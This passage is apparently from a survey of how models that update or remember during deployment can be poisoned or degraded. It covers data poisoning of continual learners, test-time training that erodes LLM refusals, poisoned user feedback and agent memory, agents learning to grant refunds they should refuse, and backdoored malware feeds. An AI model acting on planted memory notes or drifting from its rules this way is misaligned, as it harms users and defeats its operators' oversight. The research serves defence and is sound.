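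Some defences that helped against earlier attacks failed here. Ignoring uncertain inputs did not work, because the poisoned images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. Replacing the mean with the median in the normalisation layers, much as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic, still left the attack with a success rate of about 80%. CoTTA reduced the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the poisoned images raised it to about 41%. CoTTA's strong results in Su and colleagues' tests may therefore not carry over to attackers who want to change only a few predictions.

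The main experiments compare the attack with ordinary adaptation but do not report a fixed model's accuracy. They show that a selective attack is possible, but not how much accuracy an operator would lose by switching adaptation off.

Poisoning can also spread between devices. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them into a shared model. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studied devices that adapt to their own inputs before sending these changes. It found that compromised devices could substantially reduce performance across the system, even though the attacker could not see any other device's data.

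### Poisoning that makes a model forget

Attackers can also exploit the tendency of continual learners to forget. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, tested this on learners that no longer have their old data. The learners used either elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or a similar method, synaptic intelligence (SI). Both add a penalty to the loss on the new task:

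loss on new task + λ Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier tasks, and Iᵢ measures how important the parameter was for those tasks. As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The networks learned five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different order. The attacker slightly altered the images for the fifth task to make the networks forget the first. The table shows accuracy after all five tasks.

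| Method | Data for the fifth task | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on fifth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | Clean | 80.59% | 95.20% |
| EWC | Clean | 90.29% | 97.00% |
| EWC | Poisoned | 60.05% | 96.20% |
| SI | Clean | 91.02% | 97.17% |
| SI | Poisoned | 51.90% | 95.89% |

Under attack, both methods retained less of the first task than an unprotected learner did on clean data. They still learned the new task almost perfectly, and accuracy on the three tasks in between changed little. An operator without the old data can test only the new task, so the update would appear successful.

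Random noise did much less damage, reducing EWC's accuracy on the first task only to 86.57%, so the harm came from the attacker's choice of alterations. To make that choice, the attacker needed the trained model and the data for every task. The attack was also weaker and less predictable when each task contained different digits. Han and colleagues measured what the learner gained on the new task and lost on the old one in the same experiment, but did not include a model that skipped the new task.

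*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) examined two ways to make a model forget an old task. One inserts mislabelled examples from that task into the data for a new one. A small number of these did more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training, where the model sees all its data together. The other, also called PACOL, keeps every label correct but alters examples from the new task so that they change the model much as the mislabelled ones do. These examples were harder for filters to detect than those from other attacks.

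The researchers also tested generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old data for the learner to train on. By the tenth task, new data usually receive only a tenth of the weight in training, much as they would in a detector that keeps all its data. Replay was still vulnerable to poisoning. Liu and Ditzler compared learners trained with and without poisoned data. This measures the harm of an attack but not the benefit of updating.

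BrainWash, an attack that Abbasi and colleagues published in 2024, made several continual learners forget earlier tasks using only the current model and the data for the most recent task. Hu and Duan's task-to-task check might catch some of these attacks, but they tested it on CIFAR-100 against a much cruder attack. A more direct defense, where privacy rules and storage allow it, would be to keep a small, trusted set of old examples and test every update on it.

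### Whether resistance to attack survives updates

*Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* found that even unpoisoned updates can weaken a model's resistance to evasion, and Li and colleagues found the same.

Adversarial training before release gives mixed protection once a model adapts. Wu and colleagues tested two ImageNet models trained this way. With eight malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate was about 80% lower than against ordinary models, and adaptation still improved accuracy on corrupted images. But with 32 malicious images, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues found adversarial training ineffective against their attacks.

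The attacks work differently, which may explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' attack mainly distorts the statistics of one batch, and adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such distortions. Most of Cong and colleagues' attacks change the network's parameters, so they can gradually alter the values that adversarial training had set.

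## Experiments on language models that update or remember while in use

Test-time adaptation helps an image classifier recognize objects despite fog or blur. Developers of language models instead want updating to help with longer texts, the vocabulary of new fields and the preferences of individual users.

Long texts take a lot of computation because a standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters that compares each token with only about 8,000 earlier ones. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it updates some of its parameters to better predict the text it has just processed, so those parameters store a compressed version of that text. With 128,000 tokens of text, its predictions were at least as good as those of a model that compares each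 token with all earlier ones, and it ran 2.7 times faster. Each updated block also has a second part that stays fixed, to guard against forgetting.

Updating can also help with unfamiliar subjects, such as medicine or agriculture. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, developed a method that learns from users' questions without seeing any correct answers. It lowers the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

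perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The method improved performance in specialised domains by at least 20% over the original models. But making predictions more confident, as TENT does, could make language models worse.

It may seem odd that learning to predict a question should improve the answer. After a small training step of size η on a question x, the log-probability of an answer y changes by about

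η × (∇ log p(x)) · (∇ log p(y | x))

Each ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability fastest. If the two ∇s point in roughly the same direction, their product is positive, and learning the question makes the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues found a positive product in 98.75% of the batches they checked with Llama 3.1 8B. The formula also applies to harmful answers, so learning from a harmful question could make a harmful answer more likely.

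Personal preferences usually go into written memory, which leaves the parameters alone. The main kinds of learning differ in how long a change lasts and whom it can affect:

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Whose answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, reset after each answer | One answer | The person asking |
| Parameters, kept for a session | One conversation | The person in that conversation |
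| Parameters shared by all users | Until later training reverses it | Everyone |
| Written memory | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Whoever relies on that agent |

If a change lasts for only one answer or conversation, an attacker chatting with the model can affect only their own answers. The danger then is that the model gives help it should have refused. Shared updates and written memory also let an attacker harm other people.

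### Updates that weaken refusals without poisoning

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests. In the simplest setting, they briefly trained the model on the undisguised request alone, had it answer, and then restored its original parameters. They sampled ten answers to each request and counted how often at least one was harmful. When the training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to the model, the average rate rose from 4% to 17%.

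The effect varied greatly between models. In individual tests, some of which updated all the parameters, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 24% for Llama 3 8B. It rose only from 4% to 8% for Llama 3 70B, a difference of two requests, and stayed at 2% for Qwen3 32B. The researchers trained the large models with settings reused from smaller ones, so other settings might have had more effect. More training did not always produce a higher rate. Qwen3 8B reached 16% after one step but was back at 2% after five. When the researchers repeated the test through a commercial training service, neither Qwen3 8B nor a model with 120 billion parameters gave any harmful answers.

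Unlike poisoning, this loss of safety is a side effect of updating. A person asks for something harmful in plain words, as they could with a fixed model, and the provider's own update makes the model less likely to refuse. Similarly, Alssum and colleagues found that training on harmless mathematics problems weakened a model's refusals. A filter for manipulated training data would find nothing to remove, although a filter for harmful requests could still help.

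Model size gave much less protection once the attacker could also supply a few training examples. The average rate then reached 95%, with 94% for Llama 3 70B and 78% for Qwen3 32B. Large models' resistance to the side effect is therefore poor evidence that they would resist poisoning.

Both sets of figures rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and such judges can misclassify the output of a model that updating has broken. A model that has just trained on a single text may produce gibberish or repeat the request. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 useless outputs of this kind, and the automated judge classified all 50 as harmful. Adding them to a standard test for judges reduced the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. The researchers therefore counted an answer as harmful only if a second check found that it had real content, which raised the accuracy to 92.3%.

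### Updates that last for a conversation

If the model keeps its updates between messages, a user can change it gradually. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, measured how much this adds to the existing risk in a long conversation. They applied the update rule of Hu and colleagues to an adapter after each user message and discarded the adapter at the end of the session. The model learned only from the user's messages, not its own replies.

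The experiment used 100 conversations of 12 user messages, each ending in a different harmful request. Four open models received every conversation twice, once with updating and once with fixed parameters. In the updating run, the model learned from the first 11 messages but not from the final request. An automated judge scored the final answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful goal, and 7 or more counted as compliance. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with, first for a single answer and then for the best of ten.

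| Model | One answer, fixed | One answer, updating | Best of ten, fixed | Best of ten, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updating the parameters raised compliance by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer and 22.25 points for the best of ten. The two Qwen models often complied even with fixed parameters, so most of their compliance came from the conversation itself. Updating had a larger relative effect on Llama and Gemma, whose best-of-ten rates more than doubled.

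The user's messages were identical in both conditions, but the models' replies could differ, and a more helpful early reply might lead to a more harmful later one. To separate this effect from that of the changed parameters, Feng and colleagues gave the original and updated versions of Qwen3-8B only the final request, without the preceding conversation. The original model complied at least once in ten answers for 5% of requests, and the updated model did so for 35%, so the changed parameters had an effect even without the conversation.

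In another test, the models answered the same messages while learning from different text, which was either harmless messages on the same topic, harmful messages on another topic, or ordinary instructions on unrelated topics. In all three cases, best-of-ten compliance stayed within 11 points of the fixed model's rate, compared with increases of 16 to 31 points in the main test. This fits the formula for questions and answers, because a step towards predicting text on one harmful topic should mostly help with answers on that topic. It also means that updating does not help every attack. Updating gave no consistent advantage with conversations from two other published methods, and one of these methods worked less often on Llama with updating than without.

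This dependence on the text makes filtering promising. A separate safety model checked each of the first 11 messages and flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. The test used only attack conversations, so it did not measure how often the filter would interrupt harmless ones. To avoid the filter, an attacker would have to use less openly harmful messages, which might also teach the model less.

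A provider could instead look for signs of damage in the model. Antonelli and colleagues had proposed a detector that keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the beginning of a harmful answer. For each pair i, it calculates Dᵢ, the perplexity of the answer before the update minus its perplexity afterwards, and raises an alarm if

mean of Dᵢ / standard deviation of Dᵢ > threshold

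In its developers' tests, the detector caught every attack on four models that used updates on a handful of harmful examples, and it falsely flagged at most 2% of harmless updates.

When Feng and colleagues tried the detector on Qwen3-8B, it caught none of the 100 attack conversations, 73 of which had succeeded. The attacks mostly made the model more willing to answer one particular request, while the detector tests for a change across the whole list. Suppose the perplexity of one answer falls by 50 and the other 99 stay the same. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the score is 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.77 for this model. A version that checked after every update, using the same threshold, flagged 80% of attack conversations but also 81% of ordinary ones.

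The four models had about 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the chat service was simulated. The experiment compares updating and fixed models only under attack, while the 20% benefit comes from a different experiment with different models and questions.

### Feedback that changes the model for everyone

Many chat services let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and providers periodically train the shared model on these ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user who could only prompt the model and rate its answers could teach it something false.

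The researchers simulated the feedback with 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned, and used it to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They used KTO, a standard training method that makes answers with positive ratings more likely and those with negative ratings less likely. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions without any of the attacker's prompts. It chose false statements about an invented animal 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before this training. The model already chose false financial news 34% of the time before the training, and this rose to 80.7%.

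Results on open questions were more mixed. The poisoned model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers when asked to write programs. But it did not repeat the false facts in open answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. False content appeared, in 16% of answers, only after training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something the model can already do, such as writing insecure code, is easier than replacing what it has learned with a new fact. A multiple-choice score can therefore greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see the falsehood.

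The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, an attacker with 1% of the traffic could hardly move the mean, because every ordinary point pulled it back. Ordinary feedback on a chat service is mostly about other subjects, so it does little to correct the model on the attacker's subject. If this explanation is right, false claims on subjects that many honest users ask about should be harder to plant, but the experiments did not test this.

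The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a provider relying on such tests before release would probably miss the attack. Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. Their results suggest that collecting more ordinary feedback would not help much. Limiting how many ratings the provider uses from each account might help more, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

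The effect may also depend on the training method. With DPO, another common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the poisoned choice appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but the figures are much lower than KTO's. Commercial providers may also filter feedback in ways the simulation did not include.

### Poisoned notes in an agent's memory

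An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read e-mail and send replies. If it keeps notes on what it reads, an outsider can influence it by sending its owner a message. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested such attacks on five agent designs, each with four language models. The agents first processed a simulated working week of e-mails, meetings and calendar entries. The researchers then sent a malicious e-mail or invitation and later gave the agent an ordinary task. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and on average about 60% of attacks changed the agents' behavior.

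The agent was least likely to act on the malicious content when it used ExpeL, a memory design that stores past tasks as examples to learn from, with rates between 28% and 63%. The other designs mostly store facts, which the agent tends to accept as true.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared two agents that ran on the same language model but used memory differently. Hermes saves information readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and looks in its memory only when it decides to search. Across 3,240 test cases, the results were:

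| Agent | Stored the malicious content | Acted on it later, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives complete success in roughly 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues conclude that there is an "inherent tension between memory capability and security". The experiment supports the part about security, but it did not measure how much more useful Hermes was for remembering more, and it tested both agents with only one language model. In many tests, the researchers gave the agent the malicious text directly instead of letting it find the text with a tool.

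Attack success rates vary with test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack reportedly planted its content in memory over 95% of the time and usually achieved its goal in more than 70% of cases, but mostly under idealised conditions.

### How long a poisoned note keeps working

A note in an agent's memory can keep causing harm after the attacker has left. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one malicious text into something an agent read, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems over 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 7.8% of later tasks with Graphiti, the least affected system, and in 21.0% with A-MEM, the most affected. With A-MEM, it did so at least once in 45.7% of the series.

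Graphiti stored the malicious text almost every time but later retrieved it in only a third of tasks. It keeps full records but returns short facts about how things are related, and the malicious part was sometimes missing from those facts. An operator who inspected only the stored records would therefore overestimate the danger.

Poison can also spread through memory. An agent that follows a malicious note may write a new note about what it did, which then supports the old one. When the researchers tailored the malicious text to each memory system, about 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of poisoned material included such later notes, which deleting the original entry would not have removed. Tailoring also made the attacks more effective. With Letta, another of the five systems, it raised the share of affected tasks from 15.3% to 46.3%.

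A long harmless history gave some protection. In a further test, the agents had about 50 earlier conversations in memory before they read the malicious text, and the tasks covered several kinds of work. The attacker's goal then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. The 5.3% figure came from Memora, with which 45% of the series still contained at least one affected task. More old notes compete for retrieval, so each new one has less influence, much as in Kloft and Laskov's detector that keeps all its data. The same competition could presumably stop an agent from retrieving a user's genuine new instruction.

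### Filtering what an agent remembers

Existing filters look mainly for instructions to an agent. Dash and colleagues tested four of them against poisoned memory. The best caught 67.67% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks that contained obvious instructions but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Training or adapting the filters for memory attacks helped little overall. As in the backup software example, the difficulty is that a false statement about company policy can look exactly like a true one.

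Torres and colleagues therefore built a defence, AM-Sentry, that also considers where information came from. Before the agent saves a note, a language model scores it on criteria such as how trustworthy its source is, whether it contradicts other notes and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second check examines notes when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest settings, average attack success fell below 12% on three of the four language models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B.

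Screening notes reduced usefulness only slightly in most tests. With the A-Mem memory system, scores for how closely answers matched the correct ones typically fell by 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama was a less reliable judge and blocked many legitimate notes. Selecting notes for usefulness alone does not necessarily keep memory safe. A filter from earlier work that judged only whether a note would be useful still admitted 84% of the malicious ones on average.

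These attackers did not know about the defence. The gains from tailoring in *MemoryDojo* suggest that attackers who knew about it could do better, and *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences which check notes as the agent writes them become much less effective against more complex attacks. Researchers have also reported memory attacks on commercial products, so the threat is not limited to the simulated offices in these experiments.

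### Agents that become less safe through their own experience

An agent's memory can cause harm even if nobody has poisoned it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. Its 480-billion-parameter language model did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this experience, but only 54.4% when it had the stored strategies. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

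Agents that retrained themselves also became less safe. In one method, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. All the models trained this way gave more unsafe answers afterwards, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

With memory, the change could be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely until round 60, then began giving refunds it should have refused. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds please customers. The researchers tested the agent on only ten questions at a time, so the exact moment of the change is uncertain, but the example shows why a test every few months could miss the problem. The learning that was meant to improve the service caused this failure of robustness. It would also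 become a security problem if a customer noticed the pattern and exploited it.

Stored tools can also carry mistakes forward. Agents based on eight leading models of 2025 wrote small programs for one task and could reuse them in a second task where security mattered. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the program was flawed or because they used a sound program carelessly. The test had only 25 pairs of tasks, and a language model judged the results.

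Shao and colleagues tried some simple remedies. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

The same instruction reduced the average share of unsafe decisions from 71.8% to 51.4% in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's memory showed that a questionable action had earned good ratings. Without the memories, the same models made no unsafe decisions in these cases, but they also couldn't learn from earlier interactions.

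## Measurements over time: what happens when a detector is not updated

A malware detector that is not updated becomes less safe because malware writers keep changing their programs. In most of the cases so far, learning improved robustness but put security at risk. In malware detection, missing a malicious program is itself a security failure, so an operator who freezes a detector to prevent poisoning gives up security in another way. Researchers can measure that loss by training a detector on old programs and testing it on later ones.

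### Testing on later programs

The usual test of a classifier shuffles all the data, trains on nine tenths and tests on the rest. With malware, this lets the future leak into training. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a detector facing a program from March may already have trained on a near copy from June. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

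- Every training program must be older than every test program.
- Harmless and malicious programs must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may simply learn to tell old programs from new ones.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps. With too few harmless apps, false alarms become rare and the F1 score looks better than it should.

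They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on each month of 2015 and 2016. To summarise the two years in one number, they took the area under the curve of monthly scores:

AUT = (½F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N₋₁ + ½F_N) / (N − 1)

Here Fₖ is the F1 score in month k and N is the number of months, so AUT is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

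Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 on shuffled data but only 0.58 in the time-ordered test, where it detected an average of 48% of each month's malware. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features scored highest in the time-ordered test, at 0.64.

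Pendlebury and colleagues then updated Drebin and MaMaDroid every month, with labels for the apps about which each detector was least certain:

| Apps labelled over two years | Labels per month | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 300 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 750 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

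One estimate is that an average company can label about 80 programs a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 30 programs a month takes less than half a day, and labelling 300 takes about four days. Labelling every program would take more than 37 days of work a month, with almost no gain over labelling a quarter of them.

Age caused only part of the loss. Increasing malware's share of the original training data from 10% to 50% raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.53 without any updates, although false alarms over the two years rose from 274 to 4,160. With this tuning, full monthly retraining added 0.21 to the score instead of 0.36, so comparing against a badly tuned fixed detector overstates the benefit of updating.

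The researchers also tried an alternative to retraining, in which the detector withholds a verdict when it is unsure. This raised Drebin's score to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps in quarantine for somebody to inspect. The same method lowered MaMaDroid's score to 0.28.

### Choosing which programs to label

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained detectors on apps from 2012 and tracked their performance through the end of 2018. Without updates, a detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over the whole period, such a detector missed 38% of malware on average.

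Their own method uses a neural network that maps each app to a point in space. Training pulls malware of the same family close together, keeps different malware families within a distance m of each other, and pushes malware and harmless apps at least 2m apart. Malware from a family that wasn't in the training data then tends to land near other malware. To choose apps for labelling, the method treats the network's prediction for each app as correct and calculates how badly the app would then fit among its neighbours. Analysts label the apps that fit worst.

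The table compares the share of malware missed by this method with the share missed by a linear classifier that gets labels for the apps it is least certain about. That classifier was usually the best of the older methods. Both falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless apps.

| Labels per month | 2013–2018, older method | 2013–2018, new method | 2020–2021, older method | 2020–2021, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
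| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

In the first data set, labeling 200 apps a month, about 4% to 9% of the total, cut the miss rate from 38% to between 9% and 14%. On the much harder second data set, the better method missed more than a fifth of the malware even with 400 labels a month. Some months were also worse than the averages suggest. With 200 labels, the older method missed more than 20% of malware in nine months, mostly in 2014 and 2015. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, likewise found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

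Both groups simulated the analysts using stored results from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on each submitted file. Pendlebury and colleagues note that these verdicts take about a year to settle, but the simulated analysts supplied the settled label within a month. The labels therefore included a little information that would not yet have been available, which probably makes updating look more effective than it would be with real analysts, who would sometimes be wrong or late.

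### Results from 2025 and 2026

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the record to just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best of the four missed 1.7% of malware from the training years, 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of malware from 2018 onwards. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 3% throughout, perhaps because harmless apps change less. Complaints about false alarms would therefore not have alerted an operator to the decline in detection.

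The decline was uneven, with scores recovering somewhat between 2019 and 2022 before dropping again. The data also break two of the rules above. In most years about half the apps are malware, which inflates F1 scores but does not directly affect the share of malware missed. And the researchers chose the detectors' features using apps from every year, which gave the detectors a little information about later apps and probably made the decay look smaller.

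Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic comparison of the effects of updating on newer data, in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. They set each detector to falsely flag 1% of harmless programs and measured how much malware it caught. The figures below are for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, using the best of several methods for choosing which programs to label.

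| Updating | Windows programs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| 1% of new programs labelled | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| 10% labelled | 85.5% | 80.6% |
| All labelled | 86.7% | 83.1% |

Labelling 10% of the files takes a lot of work. The Windows collection holds 1.5 million files from roughly two years, so a tenth is about 6,250 files a month, which would take 78 days to label at 80 a day. Labelling 1% would take about eight days. The Android figures may understate the benefit of updating, because the stated dates of the training data (2017 to 2021) overlap with the test period (2020 to mid-2022). Unless those dates are a misprint, the fixed detector was trained on programs from part of the test period.

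A detector can also label new programs itself, without analysts, and learn from the verdicts it is most confident in. On the Windows data, detectors updated this way caught between 47% and 52% of malware, compared with 56.6% for one that was never updated. This method cannot correct a detector's blind spots, because a detector that mistakes new malware for a harmless program then trains on the wrong label. Minnei and colleagues found that self-labelling helped only when analysts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the new programs. Attackers could also exploit it by planting crafted programs among the unlabelled ones. *ADAPT* (2025), which develops a self-labelling method for malware detectors, acknowledges this risk and calls defence against it an open problem.

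### Drift that the detector causes

Malware changes partly because phones get new functions and criminals find new ways to make money. It also changes in response to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the verdicts and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) call the result *adversarial drift* in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. It differs from ordinary drift because only the malicious data change, and they change in whatever way defeats the current detector. Malware authors will alter whichever features the detector mainly relies on, such as the permissions an app requests or the web addresses in its code. The detector's designer therefore has some influence over how the malware will change next.

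Sethi and Kantardzic simulate this with an attacker who can only submit samples and see the detector's verdicts. The attacker starts with one sample, tries variations increasingly far from it, and keeps those that the detector accepts. The attacker then blends the accepted samples and adds small random changes to produce a large and varied set of attacks.

Retraining can usually restore a detector after such an attack, but not if the attacker imitates harmless data so well that the detector's features no longer distinguish the attacks from it. Experts then have to find new features, which is slow work. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a designer's first priority should be to keep attacks distinguishable, even if this makes the first evasion slightly easier. Their system, built on that principle, recovered from simulated attacks using labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

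Adversarial drift also limits what the measurements over time can show, because they replay recorded programs. The people who wrote that malware were trying to evade the commercial scanners of the day and were not reacting to Drebin, whether it was updated monthly or not at all. If a real operator froze a widely used detector, malware writers could tailor their programs to it, and it would probably decay faster than the replays suggest. But they could also respond to each update of a detector that keeps learning, which would reduce the benefit of updating. The replays therefore measure how much worse a detector performs when it ignores changes that happened independently of it, but not how large the advantage of updating would be once attackers reacted to it.

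### Poison in the shared feeds

Security companies often get new programs for training their detectors from threat feeds, where anyone can submit files and several antivirus engines label them. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how an attacker could use these feeds to plant a trigger like those in Weng and colleagues' images.

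Here the trigger is an unusual combination of properties. The attacker gives it to harmless programs before submitting them and later adds it to malware. Trustworthy labels can distinguish many attacks from real changes, but they do not help against this one, because the engines correctly label the submitted programs harmless.

The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, the collection from which Minnei and colleagues later took their Windows programs. The training set had 600,000 files, and the trigger used 8 of the detector's 2,351 features. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the data, the detector caught less than 3% of the marked malware that it would otherwise have caught. With 1,500 files, or 0.25%, it caught less than half. Accuracy on unmarked programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

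Those figures assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files, but changing a program's features can break it. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that their tool could change in ordinary Windows programs. When the trigger used only these, 1% poisoning still cut detection of malware carrying the trigger to about 56%. The harmless programs kept their harmless labels. Only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked after the tool added the trigger. An attacker who also had only a fifth of the training data and no access to the detector reduced detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% poisoning and 40 with 4%.

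They tried three defences, each of which searches the harmless training files for suspicious groups or outliers. The most successful was an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. Against the stronger versions of the attack, it found all 6,000 poisoned files and restored detection to more than 99%, but it also discarded roughly 11,000 to 15,000 clean files. It worked only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features. Against a stealthier version, whose trigger copies combinations common in real harmless software, it found only 204 of the 6,000 files. However, the stealthier version was less effective, and the detector caught 83% of the malware carrying its trigger even without any defence.

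Minnei and colleagues' results suggest that freezing a detector to protect it from poisoning makes it miss much more malware overall. Their fixed Windows detector missed 43% of all malware, while full updating cut that to 13%. A poisoned detector, by contrast, fails mainly on programs that carry one attacker's mark. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different models and thresholds, and a single marked program in the wrong place could do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones. Severi and colleagues also trained each detector only once, so their attack would work against a fixed model trained on a poisoned feed. Updating gives attackers more opportunities because each round brings in new files from strangers.

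### Adapting to new malware and resisting evasion

Updating a detector can also conflict with defending it against evasion. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffman (2021) argues that defenders must continually balance adapting to new threats with hardening their systems against deception.

The argument starts from a trade-off already seen in image classifiers, where training a model to ignore patterns that an attacker can fake may also make it ignore useful evidence. Hoffman gives the example of a commercial antivirus product that had learned to associate some character sequences with harmless files. When researchers attached those sequences to malware, the product let it through. In most fields, a designer can weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of an accident, but a designer of malware detectors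 has to choose between guarding against attackers who disguise their programs to fool the model and guarding against those who don't.

Continuous updating repeats the trade-off between robustness and security, because any update may teach the detector another pattern that attackers can fake. Hoffman adds that a vendor may train one detector on data from many customers, so events on unrelated networks can weaken a government network's protection.

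*REPLICANT* (2026) later supported part of this. It followed malware detectors for three years, measuring their F1 scores on unaltered programs and how often an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could disguise malware from it. Without updates or hardening, the average F1 score was 26.7 out of 100 and 99.9% of attacks succeeded. Updating with selected labels raised the F1 score to 49.8 but lowered the attack success rate only to 98.2%. Adversarial training alone brought the attack success rate close to zero, but the F1 score was only 29.5. Combining the two detected new malware better than adversarial training alone, but the attack success rate rose to 19.4%.

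Updating and hardening solved different problems, and combining them reduced resistance to evasion somewhat, as Hoffman expected. The combination also detected ordinary malware somewhat less well than updating alone, which had the highest F1 score of any setup. Hardening lowered the F1 score only when the detector was also updated. Freezing the detector gave no useful protection against evasion.

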